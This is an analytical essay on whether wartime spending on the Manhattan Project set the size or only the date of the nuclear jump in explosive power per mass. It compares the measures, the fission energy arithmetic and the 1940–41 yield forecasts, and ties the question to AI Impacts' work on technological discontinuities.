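# Whether wartime investment set the size or only the timing of the nuclear jump in explosive power

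## The claim that physics set the size and money set the date

An atomic bomb gets its energy from splitting the nuclei of heavy atoms, while TNT and all earlier explosives got theirs from chemical reactions. The United States built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War in a crash program called the Manhattan Project. It tested one in New Mexico in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan that August. A bomb's yield is the energy it releases, stated as the mass of TNT that would release the same amount. Its explosive power per mass is its yield divided by the mass of the whole weapon, so TNT has a value of 1 by definition. Chemists had raised explosive power per mass very slowly for about a thousand years, and the first atomic bombs then reached values in the thousands.

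Progress in explosives was very slow, then became very fast just after the American government had spent about two billion dollars on it. Katja Grace (2015) nevertheless argued in *What's up with nuclear weapons?* that "the progress was independent of the massive influx of funding", though she granted that this sounds surprising. She was writing for AI Impacts, a research project on the future of artificial intelligence.

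Grace's argument has two steps. The first is that nuclear reactions release vastly more energy per kilogram than chemical ones, with a wide gap between the weakest nuclear source and the strongest chemical one. That gap alone doesn't show that the first nuclear bombs had to be powerful. Grace pointed out that jet-powered cars can go much faster than piston-engined ones, but the first jet cars to beat piston-engined cars did so narrowly, and jet cars then kept getting faster. Early nuclear bombs might likewise have wasted nearly all their energy and exploded like weak chemical explosives until somebody improved them. The second step, on her account, is that critical mass prevented this. A chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material, and a bomb with enough material to explode at all will explode powerfully. So even if people had known about nuclear reactions for centuries and spent a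 little money on them every year, they would have gone straight from no nuclear weapons to powerful ones.

Grace called these guesses speculative and said she was no expert. She also said she didn't know how much weaker the first bombs could easily have been, which is the part of the argument that most needs checking.

### Fission, critical mass and the two routes

Fission happens when a neutron, an uncharged particle found in atomic nuclei, hits a heavy nucleus and splits it into smaller pieces. The products weigh slightly less than the original, and the missing mass is released as energy. The split also releases more neutrons, usually two for uranium according to Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, an official US history. If more than one of them, on average, splits another nucleus, the number of fissions grows exponentially in a chain reaction. According to Ord (2022), in *Lessons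 from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, getting from a single fission to a useful number means multiplying by more than 10²⁰. It takes only 80 doublings to turn one fission into about 10²⁴, roughly the number of nuclei in half a kilogram of uranium.

Neutrons also escape. They appear throughout a lump and leave through its surface. Volume grows with the cube of the radius and surface area only with the square, so a bigger lump loses a smaller share of its neutrons. Whether the reaction grows depends on *k*, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. In a small lump, *k* is below 1 and the reaction dies out. At the critical mass *k* equals 1, and above it the reaction grows. The critical mass is smaller for a denser lump and for one inside a shell that reflects neutrons back.

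The minimum applies to the amount of material and doesn't quite set a minimum for the explosion. A bomb begins to blow itself apart as soon as energy builds up inside it, and if the chain reaction starts too early, the result is a fizzle, an explosion far below the intended yield. Grace passes over this rather quickly.

The first bombs used two different materials. One was uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium and has to be separated from uranium-238. The separation takes enormous plants because the two isotopes are chemically identical and differ in mass by little more than one percent, but the bomb itself is comparatively simple.

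The plutonium route starts in a nuclear reactor, where uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. Separating plutonium from uranium chemically is much easier than separating two kinds of uranium from each other. But plutonium tends to start its chain reaction too early, which makes the bomb far harder to design.

### From December 1938 to August 1945

The American program ran on small grants in its first years and built gigantic plants in its last three. Gosling, chief historian at the US Department of Energy, gives the dates up to the end of 1942.

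| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1938 | Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discover fission in Berlin |
| October 1939 | President Roosevelt sets up a committee on uranium |
| February 1940 | The US government makes its first outlay, $6,000 |
| July 1941 | A British draft report reaches Washington with specific plans for a uranium bomb |
| 17 September 1942 | The Army puts Leslie Groves in charge of the whole project |
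| 2 December 1942 | Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieves the first self-sustaining chain reaction |
| 28 December 1942 | Roosevelt approves full-scale production plants |
| 16 July 1945 | The first test, of a plutonium bomb, in New Mexico |
| 6 and 9 August 1945 | The US drops a uranium bomb on Hiroshima and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki |

Full commitment, the point at which a government gives a bomb program the money and priority to build production plants, came in the autumn of 1942. The exact date is debatable. Ord counts from September, when Groves took over and the project got its high priority rating. Roosevelt approved the plants three months later. Gosling thinks no single decision created the project and finds that the essential pieces were in place by January 1942. The choice of date slightly changes the time to the first explosion, which came 34 months after Groves's appointment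 and just under 31 months after Roosevelt's approval.

A working bomb came about six and a half years after the discovery of fission. By Ord's count, the US spent more than a hundred times as much in the last three of those years as in the three before. The war, the money and the new physics all arrived within a few years of one another, so the dates alone are not enough to separate their effects, though the rise in spending helps explain why people credit the money.

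### The size claim and the timing claim

The idea that physics set the size and money set the date contains two separate claims, and different evidence bears on each.

The size claim is that spending less would not have made the first bomb's explosive power per mass much lower. A government with a tenth of the budget, or one that spread the same work over decades of peace, might have built its first bomb in 1950 or 1970. If the size claim is right, that bomb would still have exceeded TNT by roughly the same margin as the 1945 bomb did.

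Whether a cheap first bomb would have made the jump "much smaller" depends on how weak it was. The actual jump was between three and four powers of ten. A bomb with half the power per mass would have reduced it only slightly, but one a hundred times weaker would have removed more than half of those powers of ten. The history of explosives would then look much more like the history of jet cars.

A nuclear explosive would count against the size claim only if it were both much weaker than the 1945 bombs and much cheaper or quicker to build, so that a poorer program would have made it first. A commenter under Grace's essay objected that nuclear weapons can be almost as small as anyone likes. Low-grade plutonium gives a fizzle of less than a kiloton (1,000 tons of TNT), and the US later fielded the Davy Crockett, with a yield of about 10 tons. Someone replied that the Davy Crockett looks much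 more impressive on power per mass than on yield, and asked whether a weak bomb would have been significantly easier for the US to make. The answer matters because a government short of money has no reason to build a weak bomb that costs as much as a strong one.

Rick Korzekwa's *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (2022) examines the same issue through the history of other inventions. First versions are almost always terrible. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, for example, took a whole day to send a short message and failed completely after three weeks. The first nuclear weapon was the clearest exception that Korzekwa knew of. He attributed this to the Manhattan Project's need to produce a usable weapon quickly, in secret and from extremely scarce materials, which led its engineers to solve many practical problems before they tested anything. Without those pressures,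 he thought, they would probably have built a test device first, and it would most likely have been useless as a weapon.

The size claim could survive even if Korzekwa is right about that device. A bomb too heavy for any aircraft to lift may be useless, but extra weight lowers power per mass only in proportion. A device with the yield of the 1945 bombs and ten times their weight would still have several hundred times the explosive power of TNT per unit of mass. Scarcity is also an awkward explanation here. A smaller budget would have reduced the hurry, but it would also have made uranium-235 and plutonium even scarcer, giving designers more reason to avoid wasting them on a feeble test.

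The timing claim is that spending less would have changed the date of the first bomb, and perhaps which country built it. The nuclei and critical masses would have been the same, but the plants would have been built later or one after another. This claim could be false, because money might not have limited the project's pace. Ord divides the work into "insight", which a few very talented people supply, and "grind", which money and ordinary labor supply. He notes that no country could have found many more elite scientists during the war at any price. If insight set the pace, a much smaller budget would have delayed the bomb very little. The project might also have bought more than it needed, in which case a cheaper one could still have finished by the summer of 1945.

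The obvious evidence is the build time of later programs, meaning the time from full commitment to the first nuclear explosion. If countries with much smaller budgets took no longer than the US, that would count against the claim that money set the date. But those countries had a head start. Ord counts the fact that a bomb was feasible among the most important secrets of the war, and the bombing of Hiroshima revealed it to everyone. The Soviet program also had spies inside the American one. A raw comparison of build times therefore makes small budgets look more effective than they were.

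It is harder to show that wartime investment determined which country built the bomb first than to show that it brought the date forward. A slower American program would have come second only if the delay had been longer than its lead over the next country, and that lead depends on how fast the next country would have moved without an American bomb to copy or fear.

### Why students of AI ask about the bomb

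Much of this argument comes from people whose main interest is AI, which is still often compared to nuclear weapons. Participants at an expert meeting on the two technologies kept likening them while insisting that they differ in fundamental ways, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026). AI Impacts had the narrower aim of finding out how likely AI is to improve in one sudden jump on the way to human-level ability, since a jump could give one party a decisive advantage or leave nobody time to prepare.

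So AI Impacts looked for a base rate for such jumps. Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* reported that the project offered between $50 and $500 for strong historical examples. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) eventually covered 38 trends, from bridge spans to chess programs. Ten events clearly put a trend more than a century ahead of its earlier pace, including the first nuclear weapons. The researchers had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so the count is closer to an upper limit than to an average.

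A base rate counts the bomb as one case. To judge whether AI is similar, we have to ask why the jump happened. Grace (2020) listed four features that might be relevant: a new physical phenomenon, massive investment, the threshold in the chain reaction, and late understanding, by which she meant that physicists saw the possibility only when it was already worth pursuing on a huge scale.

The criticality threshold causes the most confusion. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), an AI theorist who expects AI to transform the world abruptly, pointed out in a debate that an hour before Fermi's pile went critical, there was an almost critical pile. A precursor can have nearly everything its successor has and still produce almost none of the effect. That is true of a single pile, but Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, warned against using the threshold to explain the jump in explosive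 power. Chemical explosives run on chain reactions too. The first bomb also came less than seven years after the discovery of fission, so even if nuclear weapons had grown stronger gradually over that time, each year would have brought roughly a thousand years of progress at the previous rate.

Grace's arithmetic is about how steep the rise was, but the size claim is about how strong the first bomb had to be. A steep rise could still have begun with weak bombs unless something ruled them out. The threshold may matter a great deal there, and Grace gave it that larger role in the essay on nuclear weapons she published a month later.

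If the gap between chemical and nuclear energy explains most of the jump, the case has little bearing on AI unless AI has some comparable untapped store, and Grace saw no obvious one. Korzekwa's reading is more worrying. If wartime pressure and a vast budget made the first bomb as good as it was, a multi-billion-dollar state effort could do the same for AI, and the first version of an important new capability might already be good enough to pose a major global risk.

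## Choosing a measure of the jump

Whether the atomic bomb was a jump depends on the measure. The bombs of 1945 had thousands of times more explosive power per unit of mass than anything before them, but they may have cost no less than TNT per ton of explosive power. One night of firebombing in March 1945 also destroyed a larger area of Tokyo than the atomic bombs destroyed in Hiroshima and Nagasaki combined.

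The size claim concerns only explosive power per unit mass. Someone who thinks money produced the jump may instead be thinking of a bomb's cost or the damage it did to a city, and a smaller budget would have affected those measures differently.

### Explosive power per mass

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* (2014) compares explosives by their power per unit mass, relative to TNT. Gunpowder has a value of about 0.5, and hexanitrobenzene, the best chemical explosive before the atomic bomb, has about 1.85. Fat Man, the plutonium bomb that the US dropped on Nagasaki, reached about 4,500, which is about 2,400 times the value for hexanitrobenzene.

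The comparison slightly understates the jump. AI Impacts counted the whole weight of Fat Man but only the filling of a chemical bomb, without its case and fuse, which makes the chemical figure too high. AI Impacts thought the effect was modest, and it probably is. If the filling made up half the weight of a chemical bomb, the true jump would be nearly 5,000-fold.

Another option is to weigh only Fat Man's filling, but it's hard to say which parts count as filling. In *Kilotons per kilogram* (2013), the historian Alex Wellerstein listed the main parts of the 4,700-kilogram bomb. The chemical explosives that squeezed the plutonium weighed about 2,400 kilograms, the outer case 1,400, and the plutonium 6.2. Counting only the plutonium gives an explosive power per mass of about three million, but the plutonium would not have exploded without the rest. Leaving out only the outer case gives about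 6,000.

Wellerstein told a reader that he preferred to count the weight of the whole bomb, since a bare warhead is probably not very useful. This is also the better way to test whether investment set the size of the jump, because a poorer or less skilled program might have needed heavier machinery to get the same explosion, and the warhead's weight alone would not show this. His round figures give about 4,300 tons of TNT equivalent per ton of bomb for Fat Man and 3,400 for the Hiroshima uranium bomb, so it matters little which of the two counts as the first.

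### Seven thousand years of progress

AI Impacts also expressed the jump in years, estimating that explosives would have taken around seven thousand years to improve that much at their earlier pace. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* defines the earlier pace as the average rate between the first and last points of the old trend, and subtracts the years that actually passed to get the final figure.

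The old trend runs from gunpowder, at 0.5 in the year 800, to hexanitrobenzene, at 1.85 in 1942. Explosive power per mass therefore rose 3.7-fold in 1,142 years. If the growth was exponential, meaning that it multiplied the total by the same factor each year, the yearly rate was

ln(3.7) ÷ 1,142 ≈ 0.00115,

where ln is the natural logarithm. That's a little over a tenth of a percent a year, or one doubling every 600 years. The jump from hexanitrobenzene to Fat Man, on the same logarithmic scale, was

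ln(4,500 ÷ 1.85) ≈ 7.8.

Dividing 7.8 by the yearly rate gives about 6,805 years. Three years passed between 1942 and 1945, which leaves 6,802.

The date of the bomb affects only that last subtraction. If the US had built the same bomb in 1955, the figure would have been 6,792 years, and in 1965 it would have been 6,782, provided that chemists had found no better explosive in the meantime. A twenty-year delay therefore changes the figure by less than a third of one percent.

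The figure of seven thousand years isn't very sensitive to the quality of the bomb either, because it depends on the logarithm of explosive power. A first bomb ten times weaker than Fat Man would still have represented about 4,800 years of progress, and one a hundred times weaker about 2,800. AI Impacts counts anything above a hundred years as a large discontinuity, so even a very poor first bomb would easily have qualified. We therefore can't use the figure to determine whether a smaller budget would have produced such a bomb.

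The choice of trend matters much more. The growth rate depends entirely on two points, one of them more than eleven centuries old. AI Impacts also tried an exponential without the gunpowder point and a straight line, and reported that the answer stayed above three thousand years in both cases. A straight line through the same two points gives a far larger number, since it rises by about 0.0012 a year and would take some 3.8 million years to reach Fat Man. The number of years is not meant literally, but no reasonable trend through the chemical explosives comes near the atomic bomb.

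### The cost of a ton of explosive power

Neither of these measures includes money. AI Impacts found no clear progress in cost per ton of TNT equivalent. In 2014 dollars, it put TNT in 1920 at about $10,500 a ton, and the same explosive power from ammonium nitrate at $5,600. The marginal cost of early atomic bombs, meaning the cost of making one more once the plants existed, was about $16,800 per ton. The average cost, which spreads the whole Manhattan Project over its first nine bombs, was about $111,000 per ton.

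These data are poor, as AI Impacts acknowledged. The marginal cost comes from an anecdote in which Charles Sweeney, the pilot on the Nagasaki mission, told an admiral just before take-off that his bomb had cost about $25 million. AI Impacts dated the TNT price to 1920, but the hearings in its footnote concern a spending bill of 1918. Prices rose so fast between those years that, if the price dates from 1918, TNT was about a third more expensive in 2014 dollars. The TNT price also covers only the filling, while the atomic figures cover complete bombs. Without a longer series of prices, AI Impacts could not calculate how many years of earlier progress the jump represented.

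An air force also has to get its explosive to the target, which costs far more than buying it. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bombs, told a Senate committee in December 1945 that he had seen a figure of $10 for each pound of explosive delivered to the enemy (reprinted in Ptak, 2019). He didn't know whether the figure was reliable, but he called it "surely not a crazy one".

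At $10 a pound, delivering 20,000 tons of ordinary explosive would have cost $400 million. Two billion dollars spread over nine bombs comes to about $220 million each. So even with the cost of the plants included, the early atomic bombs supplied explosive power at roughly half the usual delivered price, and at Sweeney's $25 million they supplied it at a sixteenth. (Neither figure includes the planes that carried the atomic bombs.)

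Oppenheimer went much further. He would not reveal what a bomb cost, but he told the senators that atomic weapons would be more than 100 times cheaper for the same tonnage, and between 10 and 100 times cheaper for the same area of destruction. A factor of 100 implies a bomb costing at most $4 million. The physicist William Shockley also estimated a hundredfold saving per square mile destroyed, in a short paper from late 1945 that Ptak (2008) described. General Arnold of the Army Air Forces thought $200 million worth of atomic bombs could have done in one day everything that B-29s did to Japan, according to Time's *World War III Preview*.

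Oppenheimer and Arnold were evidently counting only the cost of making bombs in plants that already existed. That figure is right for a general deciding whether to order more, but not for judging what two billion dollars had achieved, because it leaves out nearly all of that spending.

The early atomic bombs were anywhere from ten times more expensive than TNT to a hundred times cheaper, depending on whether one includes the costs of the plants and delivery. Grace thought the bombs were very roughly as cost-effective as older weapons, which looks about right if both costs are included.

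A smaller budget would have changed the average cost directly, and perhaps lowered it. If a slower program had built the same nine bombs for a quarter of the money, the average would have been three quarters lower, and the atomic bomb would have looked like a bigger advance. Saving money only by making fewer bombs would not have lowered the average. The average also falls as the same plants produce more weapons. AI Impacts very roughly estimates $400 a ton for some 3,000 weapons in an American plan of 2013, although some of those may be refurbished old ones.

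The lack of a jump in cost-effectiveness matters for people who expect technology to progress smoothly. AI Impacts pointed out that some plausible theories predict smooth progress much more strongly for cost-effectiveness than for explosive power per mass. The jump in power per mass is therefore only weak evidence against those theories.

### One bomb and one raid

The yield of the largest single bomb rose about as much as explosive power per mass. The heaviest conventional bomb of the war, the British Grand Slam, weighed about ten tons with its case, and Fat Man had a yield of about 20,000 tons of TNT, so the jump was at least 2,000-fold. The two measures agree because a plane can lift only so much, so the largest bombs have fairly similar weights. Without that limit, anybody can make a bigger explosion by using more explosive. A commenter on Grace's essay noted that the Lochnagar mine,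 which the British army set off under German trenches in 1916, had more than twice the power of the nuclear Davy Crockett.

Damage to cities rose much less. On the night of 9 March 1945, American B-29s dropped 1,667 tons of bombs on Tokyo, mostly incendiaries, and burned down 15 square miles of the city, according to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey. The Hiroshima bomb flattened a little over 4 square miles. Wellerstein (2014), in *Tokyo vs. Hiroshima*, put the dead at about 100,000 in Tokyo and between 90,000 and 160,000 in Hiroshima. The Survey's count for Hiroshima was lower, at 60,000 to 70,000. The atomic bomb destroyed less than a third as much area as the worst firebombing and killed about as many people.

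A bomb with the energy of 15,000 tons of TNT could do less damage than 1,667 tons of ordinary bombs partly because of geometry. A blast spreads in three dimensions while a city is nearly flat, so a thousand times the yield destroys only about a hundred times the area. The center gets far more energy than it takes to knock down a house. Incendiaries spread over a wide area waste less energy, and they only have to start fires, which the city's buildings then fuel.

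Tokyo was also an extreme case. The Survey found that no later raid on a city was as destructive, and an attack of similar size on Nagoya two days afterward destroyed only 2 square miles. Hiroshima was also a much smaller city than Tokyo, with fewer people to kill. Wellerstein applied Hiroshima's death rates at each distance from the explosion to a 1940 population map of Tokyo. He estimated that the Hiroshima bomb would have destroyed about 5 square miles there, a third of what the fires destroyed, but killed two to four times as many people. One reader objected that Hiroshima's death rates were so high partly because nobody there knew how to take cover from such a weapon, which seems a fair point against using them for other cities.

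The Survey compared the weapons more directly, by estimating what the US would have needed to do the same damage to each city and its people with conventional bombs. Hiroshima would have taken 220 B-29s carrying 2,100 tons, and Nagasaki 125 carrying 1,200 tons. Each atomic bomb needed one bomber, or three or four planes counting the weather plane and others that went along, so a conventional attack would have taken roughly 30 to 70 times as many planes in total. Per ton of bomb, the atomic weapons did a few hundred times as much damage as conventional ones, which is still an enormous jump but about a tenth of the jump in explosive power per mass.

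It also took many atomic bombs to match an air force. The Survey estimated that the two bombs dropped in August did as much damage as 3,300 tons of conventional bombs would have. American planes had dropped 42,700 tons on Japan in July alone. Measured by total destructive capacity, the atomic bomb brought no jump in 1945, and how soon it brought one depended on how many bombs the plants could make. By this measure, a smaller budget would have made an obvious difference.

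Explosive power per mass suits the claim about size best because it leaves out prices and the number of bombs and planes. But spending affects those most directly. Even if physics fixed the jump in power per mass, the size of the budget could still have determined how much destruction the US could threaten, and at what price.

| Measure | Size of the jump in 1945 | Would a smaller budget have changed it? |
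|---|---|---|
| Explosive power per mass | About 2,400-fold | Only if a cheaper first bomb would have been much weaker |
| Years of earlier progress | About 6,800, and over 3,000 on other trends | Hardly: a 20-year delay takes off 20 years, and a bomb 100 times weaker still gives about 2,800 |
| Yield of the largest single bomb | At least 2,000-fold | Only if a cheaper first bomb would have been much weaker |
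| Cost per ton, average, against TNT filling | None: about 10 times more expensive | Yes, and it might have improved |
| Cost per ton, marginal, against TNT filling | None: about 1.6 times more expensive | Possibly, if smaller plants ran less efficiently |
| Cost per ton, average, against delivered explosive | About half the price | Yes, and it might have improved |
| Area destroyed in one raid, against Tokyo | None: less than a third as much | Only if a cheaper first bomb would have been much weaker |
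| Damage per ton of bomb | A few hundred-fold | Only if a cheaper first bomb would have been much weaker |
| Total destructive capacity | None in 1945 | Yes: fewer bombs, and later |

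## Calculating how much of the jump fission physics fixed

Splitting every nucleus in a kilogram of uranium-235 releases as much energy as about 17,000 tons of TNT, or 17 million times the energy of a kilogram of TNT. Funding could not have changed that limit. But the bombs of 1945 released only a few thousand times as much energy as TNT per kilogram of total weight. They fell short of the limit by a similar factor, so the limit alone can't explain the size of the jump.

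### From one nucleus to one kilogram

The physicist Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch first estimated the energy of fission in December 1938, on a walk in Sweden, after Hahn had written to Meitner about his experiments. Their published letter left out most of the calculation. *Energy from Nuclear Fission* (Kaiser, 2020) supplies the missing steps.

A uranium nucleus contains nearly 100 protons. They all carry positive charge and repel one another, and the energy stored in that repulsion is proportional to the square of the total charge divided by the distance between the charges. A chemical reaction typically moves a single electron across the width of an atom, and the same rule gives its energy. Atoms are about 10,000 times wider than the uranium nucleus, so

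nuclear energy ÷ chemical energy ≈ 100² × 10,000 = 10⁸.

Fission releases only about a third of this, because each half of a split nucleus has half the charge in a slightly smaller space and keeps about a third of the original energy. Each chemical reaction involves roughly 1 to 10 electronvolts (a unit of energy suited to single atoms), so the estimate for one fission is tens to hundreds of millions of electronvolts.

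Meitner and Frisch estimated the energy at about 200 million electron volts, in a passage of their letter reproduced in the American Institute of Physics history *Discovery of Fission*. *Nature* published the letter in February 1939, a year before the American government spent anything on uranium. Frisch returned to his laboratory in Copenhagen, measured the fragments, and found energies on the scale they had predicted.

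Fission gets most of its energy from electric repulsion, so Grace's suggestion that nuclear energy might exceed chemical energy because it comes from the strong nuclear force instead of the electromagnetic one is mostly wrong for fission. In *A bomb without Einstein?*, Wellerstein (2014) explained to a reader that about 80 percent of the energy is the motion of the two fragments as their electric charges drive them apart. The strong force mainly holds the protons together until a neutron disturbs them. TNT also gets its energy from electric forces, but from far fewer charges much farther apart.

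A uranium-235 atom releases about 200 million electronvolts when it fissions. A TNT molecule has nearly the same mass and releases about 10 electronvolts when it explodes, so complete fission of a kilogram of uranium-235 releases about 20 million times as much energy as a kilogram of TNT. A kilogram of uranium-235 contains 2.56 × 10²⁴ atoms, and at 200 million electronvolts each they release 8.2 × 10¹³ joules, equivalent to just under 20 kilotons of TNT, which confirms the ratio.

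The usual figure of 17 kilotons is a little lower because some of the energy is released when the radioactive fragments decay, too late to add to the explosion. For plutonium, *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later* (Selby, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) counts only the prompt energy, 188.4 million electronvolts per fission, and gives 18.2 kilotons per kilogram.

### The empty range between chemical and nuclear energy

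The gap Grace pointed to between chemical and nuclear energy is a factor of about 4,000. The most energetic chemical fuel in her table is hydrogen, at 142 megajoules per kilogram (MJ/kg). The next entry up is the least energetic nuclear source, the decay of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, at 583,529 MJ/kg. Uranium fission releases about 80 million MJ/kg, more than a hundred times as much as tritium decay.

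The gap exists because chemistry rearranges the outer electrons of atoms, while nuclear reactions rearrange particles packed thousands of times closer together. No fuel can get energy from the inner electrons of heavy atoms, which are held much more tightly, because those electrons already occupy the lowest energy levels available.

The gap is even wider for explosives than for hydrogen. Hydrogen's figure leaves out the oxygen it burns with, which weighs eight times as much as the hydrogen. An explosive has to carry its own oxygen, and TNT releases only 4.6 megajoules per kilogram.

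These figures are for stored energy, however, and a bomb can release much less than it stores. Tritium is no use as a weak nuclear explosive, since half of any sample takes about twelve years to decay. But the two bombs of 1945 fell inside the empty range between hydrogen and tritium. Their yields were roughly 14,000 to 18,000 megajoules per kilogram of total bomb weight, about a hundred times more than hydrogen and at least thirty times less than tritium. So the gap between fuels did not rule out a smaller jump.

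### How two different bombs reached nearly the same figure

A bomb's explosive power per mass is the product of three numbers:

explosive power per mass = ceiling × fraction fissioned × fissile share of the bomb's mass.

The fraction fissioned is the share of the fissile material that splits before the bomb blows itself apart. Wellerstein put it at about 1.3 percent for the Hiroshima bomb, which contained 64 kilograms of uranium in a total of 4,400, and about 15 percent for the Nagasaki bomb, which contained 6.2 kilograms of plutonium in 4,700. With those figures,

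Hiroshima: 17,000,000 × 0.013 × (64 ÷ 4,400) ≈ 3,200

Nagasaki: 18,200,000 × 0.15 × (6.2 ÷ 4,700) ≈ 3,600.

These figures are lower than the 3,400 and 4,300 that come from dividing the yields by the weights. For Hiroshima the difference is only rounding, but the close match isn't an independent check, because Wellerstein calculated the fraction fissioned from the yield.

The discrepancy for Nagasaki is larger, partly because some of the roughly 120 kilograms of ordinary uranium around the plutonium core also fissioned. *Reinvestigation of the Yield of the Trinity Device* (Norman, Thomas and Guillaumon, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of the New Mexico test, whose device had a similar core and uranium shell. That analysis attributes 14.5 of the 21 kilotons to the plutonium and 6.5 to the uranium around it. On that split, about 13 percent of the plutonium fissioned. If the plutonium had produced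 the whole yield, the figure would be 19 percent, so the usual 15 percent is a rough figure.

Even the total yield of that test is in dispute. Los Alamos first put it at about 18 kilotons and later at 21. Selby and colleagues, who work there, raised it to 24.8 after analyzing thirteen pieces of the glass that the explosion made from desert sand. Norman and colleagues got only 9.1 kilotons, give or take 4.5, from four pieces they had bought, though they take that as the plutonium's share alone. They also assumed that radioactive cesium settled into the glass in the same proportion as plutonium, which they admit makes their figure too low. Selby and colleagues avoided cesium for that reason and are probably closer. The dispute matters little for a jump of several thousandfold, since the rise from 18 to 24.8 is less than 40 percent.

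The Nagasaki bomb fissioned over ten times as large a share of its fuel as the Hiroshima bomb, but fuel made up about a tenth as large a share of its weight. More of the fuel fissioned because chemical explosives squeezed the plutonium, but the weight of those explosives and of the 520-kilogram aluminum sphere that held the assembly together almost exactly cancelled the gain in energy per kilogram of bomb.

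Each bomb fissioned roughly a kilogram of material and weighed about four and a half tons. The weights were similar because the same kind of bomber had to carry both. The similar amounts of fissioned material look more like a coincidence. The physics of fission doesn't fix the amount at a kilogram, and the bomb that replaced the Nagasaki design after the war weighed the same and had a bigger yield.

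Later weapons varied far more than the first two bombs. Wellerstein quoted the weapon designer Theodore Taylor, who wrote in 1987 that pure fission warheads had ranged from about 0.0005 to 0.1 kilotons per kilogram, or 500 to 100,000 times the explosive power of TNT. All had essentially the same ceiling, and even the best reached less than one percent of it. The close agreement between the first two bombs is therefore poor evidence that physics fixed the value near 4,000.

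### What physicists predicted before the money arrived

Forecasts are better evidence. If the bomb's power came from wartime spending, physicists working from theory and small experiments should have had trouble predicting it. Three groups tried to predict it in 1940 and 1941, before Roosevelt approved the production plants.

Frisch had moved to Birmingham by then. Around February 1940 he asked Rudolf Peierls, another refugee physicist there, what would happen if someone had a large sample of pure uranium-235. In *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* (1940), they put the critical mass at 600 grams. For a sphere of 4.7 kilograms, they calculated that about a tenth of the fission energy would be released before the uranium expanded too far for the reaction to continue. That is about 10 kilotons, within a factor of about two of the yields of both wartime bombs, according to *Comparison between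 historic nuclear explosion yield formulas* (2021).

Many copies of the memorandum contain a transcription error that makes this energy a hundred times larger. The faulty copies imply nearly 1,000 kilotons, which is impossible because 4.7 kilograms of uranium could release only about 80 kilotons even if all of it fissioned.

In the part of the memorandum meant for officials, Frisch and Peierls gave a lower estimate, comparing the explosion to 1,000 tons of dynamite, or about 1,600 tons of TNT. Reed (2025), in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, called this "ultimately very conservative". The two estimates, made in the same month, differ by a factor of about six, and only the higher one is close to the actual yield.

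Frisch and Peierls's big mistake was underestimating the critical mass. Reed gives the modern value as about 46 kilograms, nearly 80 times theirs, and attributes the error to an overestimate of how readily neutrons split uranium-235. They therefore assumed a bomb with about one-fourteenth as much uranium as the Hiroshima bomb, and expected about eight times as large a share of it to fission. These errors nearly cancelled, so their estimate of 10 kilotons was accurate partly by luck.

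The British government set up the MAUD Committee to follow up the memorandum. In July 1941 the committee reported that a bomb with 25 pounds (about 11 kilograms) of uranium-235 would do as much damage as 1,800 tons of TNT (MAUD Committee 1941). According to Ord, the committee estimated that the bomb would release about 3.6 kilotons of energy. The Hiroshima bomb released about four times that but used about six times as much uranium.

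Of the three reports, only this one lets us compare explosive power per mass for the whole weapon. The committee proposed to fire two pieces of uranium together in a gun, which it expected to weigh no more than a ton. With a yield of 3.6 kilotons, such a bomb would have had about 3,500 times the explosive power of TNT per mass. The Hiroshima bomb, which worked on the same principle, reached 3,400. It had about four times the expected weight and four times the expected yield, so the agreement is again partly luck.

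In the United States, a National Academy of Sciences committee chaired by the physicist Arthur Compton issued three reports in 1941, but only the November report focused on the bomb. In that report, the National Academy of Sciences (1941) estimated that a bomb would need between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235 and would release 1 to 5 percent of the uranium's fission energy. It put the energy released at about 300 tons of TNT per kilogram of uranium, compared with about 230 tons per kilogram for the Hiroshima bomb.

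| | Uranium in the bomb | Yield | Yield per kilogram of uranium | Fraction fissioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frisch and Peierls, March 1940 | 4.7 kg | About 10 kt | About 2,000 tons | About 10% |
| MAUD Committee, July 1941 | About 11 kg | About 3.6 kt | About 320 tons | About 2% |
| National Academy of Sciences, November 1941 | 2 to 100 kg | 0.6 to 30 kt | About 300 tons | 1 to 5% |
| Hiroshima bomb, August 1945 | 64 kg | About 15 kt | About 230 tons | About 1.3% |

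(The academy's yields follow from its figure of 300 tons per kilogram, and the MAUD fraction from its yield. Only about 80 percent of the uranium in the Hiroshima bomb was uranium-235, so counting that alone would raise its last two figures by a quarter.)

The academy estimated destructive effect less successfully. It thought that such a fast explosion would waste most of its energy as heat, and cut the figure to 30 tons of TNT per kilogram of uranium, though it knew that the British physicist G. I. Taylor had reportedly made no such deduction. For the uranium used at Hiroshima, this comes to about 1,900 tons, very close to the 2,100 tons of conventional bombs that the Strategic Bombing Survey thought the same damage would have required. The agreement is mostly accidental, because much of the shortfall in destructive effect at Hiroshima came from concentrating the explosion in one place.

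### What the forecasts say about the size claim

All three groups expected a few kilograms or tens of kilograms of uranium to explode with the force of thousands of tons of TNT, and they were right to within about a factor of ten. By November 1941 the forecast of yield per kilogram was off by less than a third. No government had yet built a production plant, and nobody had more than a trace of separated uranium-235.

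The critical mass remained the largest uncertainty. Ord recounts that Francis Perrin, a physicist in Paris, published an estimate of 44 tons of uranium in May 1939, less than a year before Frisch and Peierls arrived at 600 grams. Perrin had not considered fast neutrons in nearly pure uranium-235, which make so small a bomb possible. By March 1943 the estimate at Los Alamos was about 60 kilograms for uranium-235 without a reflecting shell, according to *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021).

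That uncertainty mattered much more for the cost of a bomb than for its explosive power per mass. The academy said at the time that the exact mass within its range of 2 to 100 kilograms wasn't of major importance, because a bomb that needed more uranium would also be more destructive. But the uranium had to come from separation plants, so an error in the critical mass led directly to errors in the forecasts of cost and date.

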